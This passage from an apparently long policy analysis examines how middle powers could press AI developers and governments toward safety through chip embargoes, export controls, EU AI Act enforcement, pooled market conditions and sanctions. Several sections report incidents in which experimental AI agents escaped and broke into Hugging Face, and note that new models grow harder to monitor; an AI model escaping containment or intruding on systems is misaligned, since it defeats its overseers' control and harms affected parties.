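Software would keep improving during the stop. If its efficiency triples in that year, the rate assumed in MIRI's draft agreement, the installed chips could do the work of 300 at today's efficiency. Without the stop, developers would have had the equivalent of 750. The stop would therefore leave them with 60% less computing capacity, but still three times as much as they started with, and more than a year of new chips would have given them without better software.

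It is also possible to express the loss as a delay. Let *g* be the factor by which hardware grows each year and *s* the factor by which software efficiency grows. Without a stop, developers reach *g* × *s* times today's level after one year. With a stop that continues until they catch up, they depend on *s* alone, and they reach the same level late by

ln *g* / ln *s* years.

With *g* = 2.5 and *s* = 3, the delay is 0.83 years, or ten months. If software did not improve at all, developers would not reach the higher level until the stop ended.

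Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, its latest figure, which is close to the growth assumed for hardware. It also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock eventually grows at that rate too.

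In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure is just below that interval, partly because it leaves out the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The figures for software are much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. It also cites estimates of threefold and fourfold yearly gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, which includes gains of tenfold or more, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly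 a factor of ten.

| Yearly hardware growth | Yearly software gain | After one year, no stop | After one year, full stop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | None | 250 | 100 | Until the stop ends |
| 2.5 | 3 | 750 | 300 | 10 months |
| 2.6 (Epoch AI, latest) | 2.8 | 730 | 280 | 11 months |
| 4.1 (top of the January interval) | 2.8 | 1,150 | 280 | 16 months |
| 2.6 | 10 | 2,600 | 1,000 | 5 months |

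One outlying estimate implies that the embargo would cause a delay of less than three months, but it is a poor guide to progress at the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's capability falls 60-fold a year. Catching up with a known result is easier than going beyond it, and the figure depends on the author's own weighting of different levels of capability.

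The calculation probably understates the delay because it treats hardware and software progress as independent. Researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips, so a stop in chip supplies would probably slow software progress too. Companies could offset part of this by moving chips from serving customers to research, but they would lose revenue. Even if they didn't move any chips, a stop would hurt their ability to serve customers more than their research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a year without new chips would leave companies with only 22% of the capacity they expected for running agents.

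The effect of a chip embargo depends heavily on when it starts. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* points out that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of all AI computing power. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, they make up 84% of it. An embargo now would not take away any of the computing power developers already have, but one imposed two years ago would have left them with about a sixth of it.

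### American parts in foreign machines

The United States claims the power to restrict where Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies sell. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls, which legally limit sales of certain goods, software and services abroad, to some products that foreign companies make with American technology. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American design software and machines, the US government can treat the chip as a direct product of that technology and require the factory to get an American licence before selling it to a named buyer. A company that sells without a licence risks fines and losing its American suppliers. In 2020 the rule led TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

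Under a separate rule, a foreign machine usually falls under American export controls when controlled American parts exceed 25% of its value, but Washington can lower the threshold to zero. It did so in October 2023 for some ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. In December 2024 it extended the direct product rule to more foreign chipmaking tools, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had suitable controls of their own. Both governments can therefore set their own export controls only as long as Washington accepts them.

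These rules restrict sales to China and other targets. They do not require ASML to sell to anyone, and the Dutch government could lawfully refuse a licence for a shipment to Arizona. Although the EU has a single trade policy, EU law lets a member state control such exports on its own on grounds of public security.

The practical obstacle is that suppliers outside the United States rely on American technology. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. If Washington blocked their export, ASML could not finish a machine for any customer. Japanese toolmakers also use American parts, and every advanced chip factory in Taiwan and South Korea depends on machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

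Brookings concludes that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies to exert pressure, because this would invite a confrontation, and should instead treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. That is sound advice for governments that want to stay technologically independent. A government that expected superintelligence to end in catastrophe might accept the confrontation, but it would have to be willing to lose its chip industry for a delay.

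### The Dutch and Japanese controls on China

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools after the United States asked them to. In October 2022 the United States barred its companies from selling advanced chipmaking tools to China without a licence. American toolmakers feared losing customers to foreign rivals, and the Biden administration pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules. In January 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not simply sign up to the American measures. Later that month the three governments reached an understanding, which they did not publish.

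Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin layers on them and etching them. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use a longer wavelength than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure. ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019, also under American pressure. In September 2024 the Dutch added two older DUV models that American rules already covered. The Dutch government justified its controls by the military uses of advanced chips and its wish to keep a technological lead, and did not mention AI safety.

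Chinese chipmakers responded by buying what they still could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, as customers took delivery of earlier orders and stocked up on permitted models. In 2023 SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, produced an advanced processor for Huawei by exposing the same layers several times on DUV machines, which is slower and ruins more chips than using EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

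By 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This was partly because Nvidia's official exports had paused. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their speed in practice. China remained far behind in total capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

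The lack of EUV machines probably explains part of this gap, but it is hard to say how much because the United States was also restricting sales of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. The controls kept China from making as many good chips as it wanted, but they gave it no reason to make its AI safer, because neither government offered to lift them in return for a safety test or a limit on training.

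### What is left to withhold from Beijing?

Outside governments cannot threaten to withhold machines that China already cannot buy, but they could still bar companies from servicing the DUV machines in Chinese factories or from selling China photoresist and other materials. Liu notes that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest producer of the raw material. But these are now the supplies Chinese companies have the most reason to replace.

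Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. That figure covers the whole economy, which uses chips in everything from cars to washing machines. A broad chip embargo would therefore hurt China's economy badly, but it would do less damage to Chinese AI, which relies increasingly on Huawei's chips. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths.

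An embargo on finished AI chips could even change who leads the AI race. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, based on Epoch AI's figures. If American capacity stood still while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because Chinese chipmakers also struggle to obtain high-bandwidth memory. Even so, officials in Washington would see the embargo as helping China, and a coalition that wanted to treat both powers alike would have to cut off Huawei's foreign supplies at the same time.

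Outside governments could instead offer China access to ASML's best chipmaking machines in return for inspections of Chinese AI projects. This would be a real inducement, since China has spent years trying to get the machines. But the sale would need Washington's consent, because the machines contain American parts. It would also speed up Chinese AI, so the inspections would have to improve safety by more than the extra computing power reduced it.

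### Gulf money and foreign data centres

The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed the Call for Control, and Gulf funds have put large sums into American AI. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. These companies rely on outside investors more than Google or Microsoft do, so a large fund could ask for independent testing as a condition of its next investment.

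The fund would have little power if the company refused, because it cannot take back money already spent and other investors are eager to replace it. It would have even less power over Google and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their AI work from their own revenue. The Emirates also want American chips for their own data centres, so Washington could easily respond by withholding them.

Unlike a supplier, a country that hosts data centres can turn off chips that are already installed. It could do so immediately by withdrawing a permit or cutting the power. But only about 18% of AI computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, and some of that serves the host countries themselves. If all these countries shut down their AI data centres, new chips would make up the loss in about two and a half months at the current rate of growth.

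Countries that host data centres may have more influence over particular Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* explains that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in other countries, subject to restrictions on its use and checks against sanctions lists. A Chinese company that cannot get enough good chips at home may therefore depend on a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The host government could require the company to submit its models for testing before renting more computing power, without needing a licence from Washington.

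## Could they make market access depend on safety?

Almost any government could set terms for the AI products that companies sell to its hospitals, banks and citizens, even if the country has no chip factories or data centres. The European Union already does. Its AI Act applies to both American and Chinese developers, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them heavily. But the law mainly covers models that companies offer for sale, so a developer may still be free to train a dangerous model and use it in its own country.

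### How developers respond to a condition

A government sets a requirement, such as an independent safety test, and forbids the sale of any model that has not met it. The developer can then comply, delay the launch in that country, leave out the features that don't meet the requirement, or not sell the model there at all.

European privacy rules have already led to all four responses. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries that May but kept it out of the EU until July. In April 2024 OpenAI gave paying customers a version of ChatGPT that remembered earlier conversations, except in Europe and South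 Korea. A few months later Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU.

A developer will usually comply with a market's safety rules if selling there brings in more profit than complying would cost, including lost time. Incident reports and safety tests cost little compared with sales to 450 million Europeans. A limit on training would cost far more, because it would weaken the products the developer sells in every market. A government that controls access to only one market is therefore much more likely to win the mildest demands than a slowdown.

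### When would a rule spread?

Firms often follow EU rules worldwide because making separate products for the EU would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It requires a market too valuable for firms to leave, a regulator able to enforce the rule, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions.

The cost of splitting an AI product into versions for each market depends on which part of the product a rule affects. Developers train one large model and serve it to the whole world, so if a rule changes how they train it, customers everywhere get the changed model. Leicht is sceptical of the whole approach, but he accepts that a condition for entering a vital market becomes a rule on development if a separate product for that market isn't feasible.

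Filters, labels, age checks and release dates are much easier to limit to one region. A developer facing a 30-day test in Europe could launch in the United States immediately and in Europe a month later, and Americans would notice no difference. Europeans would still be exposed to agents that escaped from American servers. Publishing the test's findings could still help people elsewhere, because a model that helps to make weapons in Europe does so in other countries too.

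### The duties in the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models have additional duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

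Article 55 sets out the additional duties. Developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The Act therefore requires incident reporting and testing, but it does not limit training or require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model.

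The law is less clear about who must do the testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described using outside experts as a legal duty, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 requires an evaluation without saying that outsiders must carry it out. The detailed expectation that developers use independent evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and a company that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests are enough.

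These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone for another year (Soares, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as it confirmed in a statement after the summer's security breaches (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

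### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak had already reported them on 26 August. The Mondaq article says developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. Companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to supply them.

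OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens any system of incident reporting, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

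The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

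So far the Commission has obtained answers from developers, which is more than most outside governments can demand, but there is no public evidence that it has made a developer change how it trains or tests a model. It also has few people for the work, with Agence Europe reporting earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, but for now it relies heavily on what developers tell it.

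European officials have gained some access to the strongest models, though not necessarily because of the Act. In the spring Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a group of mainly American companies and government agencies (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic had offered the agency access before the Commission could compel it to do so.

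### What would a developer lose?

A developer with $70 billion in yearly turnover could be fined at most 3% of that, or $2.1 billion. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Closing the market would cost such a developer much more, but how much more depends on its European sales. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish revenue by region, so the nearest public figures come from larger technology companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about half of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, including 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Microsoft also earns about half abroad. But these figures include advertising and office software and do not separate the EU from its neighbours. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, but this is a poor guide to revenue because many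 of those users pay nothing.

The table therefore shows a range of possible EU shares for the $70 billion developer.

| EU share of revenue | Yearly revenue from the EU | Time in which EU sales would bring in $2.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 billion | 110 days |
| 20% | $14 billion | 55 days |
| 30% | $21 billion | 37 days |

If Europe provides 20% of a company's revenue, the largest fine equals less than two months of its European revenue. A company might reasonably pay that and carry on rather than accept a long delay to a new model. It would find a closed market much harder to ignore. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam similarly predicted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

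Revenue overstates the loss, though, because a developer that leaves Europe no longer pays for the computing power its European customers used. If that computing power cost half of its European revenue, the loss at a 20% share would be $7 billion a year, still more than three times the fine. A developer short of chips could also use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere, and might lose very little at first.

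Fines are a greater threat to companies that earn most of their money from products other than AI. Three per cent of Alphabet's turnover in 2024 was about $10.5 billion, which may exceed what Google earns from AI in Europe. Such companies sometimes adapt to EU law. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a separate law on competition in digital markets, and by September Google had changed how it displayed search results, etailment reported.

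Much less is known about Chinese developers. DeepSeek, for example, is a private company and publishes no accounts. MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported earning most of its revenue abroad. But a developer that earns nearly all its revenue in China would lose little if it were shut out of the European market.

Several leading Chinese companies also let anyone download their models. A downloaded copy earns the developer nothing directly, and a European company can run it on its own computers without permission. The Commission could forbid the developer to offer the model in Europe and order European websites to remove it, but neither measure would remove copies already in use. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to downloadable models too, but it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business. A safety condition would therefore put more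 pressure on American developers than on Chinese ones, and officials in Washington would quickly notice.

### Models that never go on sale

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Constantin reported that some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the summer's incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex (2026) that this reading would create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts to operate in the real world. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but its drafters were thinking of planned trials, and a court may not count an accidental escape as such testing.

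Some of the EU's duties do reach back into development:

- Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once training passes 10^25 operations, or once they know that it will.
- The risks they must assess and reduce under Article 55 include those that arise from development.
- They must document how they trained and tested the model.

The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel where engineers and contractors can report a developer. These people may know about models the company has never announced.

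The Commission may be able to get around the research exemption by using the duty to assess development risks. Bloomberg's sources said it could treat the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts agreed, a developer that sells in Europe would be accountable there for dangerous tests it runs in California.

Even then, the duties would probably not cover a model that a company never intends to sell in Europe. This is a large gap, because a developer would benefit most from a system that automates AI research by using it internally. The developer could use it for months, and build a stronger model with it, before offering either one to customers.

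A government could close the gap by attaching the condition to the company instead of the product. It would let a developer sell its ordinary chatbot only if inspectors could also examine the developer's most capable internal models. EU law does not go this far. American officials would object to such a rule as European control over work done in the United States, much as foreign governments objected when the EU charged their airlines for emissions outside European airspace. But a coalition worried mainly about superintelligence would need such a condition.

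### Pooling several markets

Gordon LaForge, a policy analyst, and Robert C. Orr, a former UN official, want governments to combine their markets. In an October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose requiring developers to pass tests before release and submit to independent audits if they want to sell in any participating country. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU as possible participants. These governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and would agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

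The IMF's estimates for 2025 put the EU at about 18% of world output and the whole group at about 29%. If a developer with $70 billion in sales sold in proportion to output, about $13 billion would come from the EU and about $20 billion from the group. The actual gap between the two is probably smaller, since Indian and Brazilian customers are likely to spend less on AI per dollar of national output.

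Pooling would help small markets most. South Africa produces less than half a per cent of the world's output, so a developer might leave if the country demanded its own test. The developer would have a good reason to take a single test that opened the whole group's market. Panellists at the New Delhi summit made a related argument about countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

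Most of these governments have no law that could support such a condition. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and India relies on voluntary guidelines. The EU would be the only member with strong powers at the start. The others could begin with public contracts, since a health ministry can insist on a tested model without new legislation.

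Members would also have to trust one another's evaluators. If passing any one member's test gave access to the whole market, developers would choose the most lenient country, and that country would have an incentive to stay lenient to attract them. A joint testing body would avoid this, but governments would have to pay for it and accept its findings even when it rejected a model their own companies wanted.

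The threat to close the market would be credible only if members could do without the product. They lost access to two models in June 2026, when an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the order was lifted, as Brookings recounts. A coalition that excluded a model would impose a similar loss on its own companies, while their American competitors kept using it.

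### Can such rules survive political attention?

In an essay from January 2026, Leicht argues that market rules work best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials negotiated the EU's data protection law in technical language, and companies built departments to comply with it before opposition could form. Presidents are now watching AI. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government to intervene, and Leicht doubts that the EU would hold out. This objection applies especially to the LaForge and Orr plan, because it would announce in advance that a coalition intends to use its markets against American companies.

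Events since then have only partly supported him. He cites the repeated delays to the AI Act, but the latest delays don't affect the rules on general-purpose models. They affect other provisions, such as rules on AI in education and migration, which are now expected in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered its questions. But answering questions demands little, and Leicht claims that enforcement will fail once it demands a lot. The planned proceedings could show whether he is right. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and his administration has threatened to retaliate against its digital rules.

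Leicht also doubts that the Act adds much to SB-53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The two laws overlap on transparency, but SB-53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, compared with a possible $2.1 billion in the example above. California also cannot order a developer to withdraw a model from Europe.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch wants governments to enforce existing law before they negotiate a treaty. He argues in cash.ch's report that they are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend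 on what companies declare about themselves.

Existing law will not achieve everything Spielkamp wants. The AI Act has no prison sentences, and laws against computer intrusion generally require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent escaped by accident. But the Commission can act now, without a treaty or new partners, and a successful order against one developer would give other governments a rule to copy. If the Commission is unwilling to issue such an order, despite the EU's large market and detailed law, developers will have little reason to fear a looser coalition with no tests or penalties in place.

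## When do sanctions change what a great power does?

Researchers' estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 5% of cases to more than half. Both optimists and pessimists have found that small demands are more likely to succeed than large ones. Weaker states have rarely used sanctions against the United States or China over anything except trade, so these statistics are only a rough guide to what a coalition could achieve. In 2025, however, China restricted supplies of a few metals and the United States backed down on several of its own measures.

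### Why the success rates differ

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) made the best-known count of successful sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 cases from the First World War to 2000, which gave 204 results because some cases had several targets or phases. They rated each result from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two ratings and required a score of at least 9, so a partly achieved goal (3) to which sanctions made a modest contribution (3) just counts as a success.

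By this measure, sanctions succeeded 70 times, or 34% of the time.

| Aim of the sanctions | Results | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of government, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |

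Freeing a political prisoner is a modest change in this scheme, and giving up territory is a major one. Reporting AI incidents would probably count as modest, and halting work on superintelligence would certainly be major. Even modest demands have become harder to win. They succeeded in 7 of 11 cases before 1970 but only 16 of 35 afterwards, according to figures updated to 2014 in the online magazine Cato Unbound.

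In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition of the study had counted as successes. He agreed that 5 were successes. He attributed 18 of the others to military force or the threat of it, and found that the target had made no meaningful concession in 8. Another 6 were commercial disputes, and the evidence was inconclusive in the remaining 3.

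The five successes he accepted were mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British citizens accused of spying, El Salvador agreed not to free three murderers, and Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant, and Nepal agreed not to buy Chinese weapons. The Soviet Union was the only great power among the five targets.

Pape wanted to know what sanctions can achieve on their own, so he didn't count a case as a success if force explained the result better. Hufbauer and colleagues also counted cases in which sanctions had helped alongside other pressure. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author, defended their study, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin thinks the two sides are largely talking about different things. Pape's question is more relevant to middle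 powers, because they could not credibly threaten the United States or China with force.

Both counts miss many threats that worked. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions found in news archives, including 567 that never went beyond a threat. The target gave in, at least partly, in 27% of all cases, or 41% if negotiated settlements count as successes. Leaving out cases that were still open or had no known outcome raises these figures to 38% and 56%.

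Under the broader definition there were 576 successes, and 262 of them came before anyone had imposed sanctions. A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than complying will often give in at the threat. Sanctions therefore fall disproportionately on governments that have already decided they can bear them, which makes sanctions look weaker than they are. But nearly half the cases in this collection are trade disputes, which Pape excluded and governments routinely settle.

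The newest large collection of sanctions cases, *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues), has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Economists have used this database to measure the damage sanctions do (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, *Economic Sanctions*, 2025). The Bundesbank's *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (2026) draws on 795 pairs of countries between which complete trade sanctions began and later ended. Trade typically recovered if the sanctions had lasted six years or less, but showed little sign of recovering fully after longer ones. A coalition could therefore hope to regain its American or Chinese customers if it won quickly, but might lose many of them for good in a long campaign.

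### Which targets give way?

Sanctions succeed more often against friendly governments than hostile ones. In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, they succeeded 46% of the time when the two sides had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral and 19% when they were hostile. Daniel Drezner explained why in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). A government that expects more conflict with the sanctioning state worries that giving in now will weaken it in the next dispute, whereas an ally has less reason to fear this. Democracies also gave way more often (47%) than autocracies (28%).

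Both patterns suggest that a coalition would do better with Washington than with Beijing, since many of the governments that signed the Call for Control are American allies. But most of the friendly targets in the study were much weaker than the country pressing them. The sanctioning side had the larger economy in all but 16 cases, and in four-fifths of cases its economy was more than ten times as large. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant when it depended on American troops for its defence, whereas Germany and Japan would be asking for a concession from the country that defends them.

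Attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to AI in this record. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions, or the threat of them, with helping to restrain South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Iraq. Pape disputes the Taiwanese case, because Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Sanctions probably delayed India, Pakistan and North Korea by years, but all three built the bomb. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions could no longer coerce a country once its leaders had made nuclear weapons an overriding goal. American or Chinese leaders who saw superintelligence the same way would be similarly hard to coerce.

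The effect of the severity of sanctions is less clear. Leaving out the extreme case of Iraq, Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income and failed ones 1.6%. In Pape's smaller set of cases, the loss had no statistically significant relationship with success, and Iraq held out for years after losing nearly half its income. But severe threats may work better than mild ones. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid and sanctions threats, cites research led by Navin Bapat that found threats of severe costs far more effective.

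The evidence on large coalitions is also mixed. Morgan and colleagues report that targets gave in to 51% of sanctions by several countries, compared with 31% of sanctions by one country. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful and failed sanctions had similar levels of international cooperation overall, though among sanctions seeking major policy changes, the successful ones tended to have more. A larger coalition leaves the target fewer alternative suppliers, but its members may agree only on weak measures. Governments may also be more willing to join a campaign that was likely to win anyway, which would make coalitions look more effective than they are.

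Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose their strongest sanctions at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. Conjecture and ControlAI propose the opposite, a coalition that raises its penalties one red line at a time. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4, but this does not prove that gradual pressure causes failure, since sanctions against stubborn targets last longer anyway. Even successful sanctions over modest demands took three and a half years, which is more worrying for a coalition.

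### How often have the two powers been targets?

Hufbauer and colleagues note that the United States has rarely been a target of sanctions. Their examples are the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, which they scored as a failure, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973. China was the target in five of their cases with major aims. The pressure came from the United States and its partners or from the Soviet Union, and it failed each time.

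Morgan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the United States was the most frequent target, with 103 cases, while China had about 45. They counted threats and trade disputes, and they warn that their search methods may have favoured cases involving the United States. Many of the 103 were probably quarrels over tariffs and market access. The cases are evidence that other governments do threaten the United States, but they are little help in judging whether it would change a policy it considers vital to its security.

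A country can sometimes change the policy of one with a larger economy. In the early 1990s China's economy was about a third the size of France's, yet China persuaded France to stop selling arms to Taiwan. France lost some export contracts, but the concession did not weaken its own defences.

### A rule for when a government yields

A simple rule captures much of this evidence. A government yields when

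*p* × *S* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the sanctions hold, *S* is what they would cost the target if they did, and *C* is what it would lose by complying. The earlier inequality for joining a sanctions coalition treated the cost of sanctions as certain. In practice, a target that expects the coalition to fall apart will discount that cost.

Suppose sanctions would cost the United States $300 billion a year if they held, and they have a 30% chance of holding. Their expected cost is $90 billion a year. To avoid them, the government should accept a testing rule that costs $10 billion a year, but it should refuse a halt that means forgoing $700 billion.

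| Demand | Yearly cost of complying | Expected cost of sanctions | Does the government yield? | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | $10 billion | $90 billion | Yes | Above 3% |
| Testing rule, with $100 billion of feared further demands | $110 billion | $90 billion | No | Above 37% |
| Halt | $700 billion | $90 billion | No | Even certainty is not enough |

The middle row is based on Drezner's argument about future conflict. If American officials believe that accepting a test will encourage the coalition to demand limits on training next, they have more reason to refuse the test, even if the test itself would be a small burden. A coalition could reduce this fear by promising in writing to lift the penalties once testing begins, but that would make it harder to ask for more later.

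The coalition would need much harsher sanctions to secure a halt. If the sanctions had a 30% chance of holding, they would have to threaten a loss of more than $2.3 trillion a year, or about 8% of American output. But a president who came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone would no longer count the whole $700 billion as a loss, and might accept a halt under much weaker sanctions.

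Even the favourable result for testing may be too optimistic. A loss of $300 billion is about 1% of American output. In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions with modest demands cost the target an average of 2.6% of its income when they succeeded and 1.1% when they failed. The rule also treats a country as one decision-maker, but leaders care more about some losses than others. Pape notes that in Rhodesia, which was under UN sanctions from the 1960s, black people's incomes fell while white people's living standards rose. American politicians might similarly protect the AI companies and let other exporters bear the cost.

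### The Arab oil embargo

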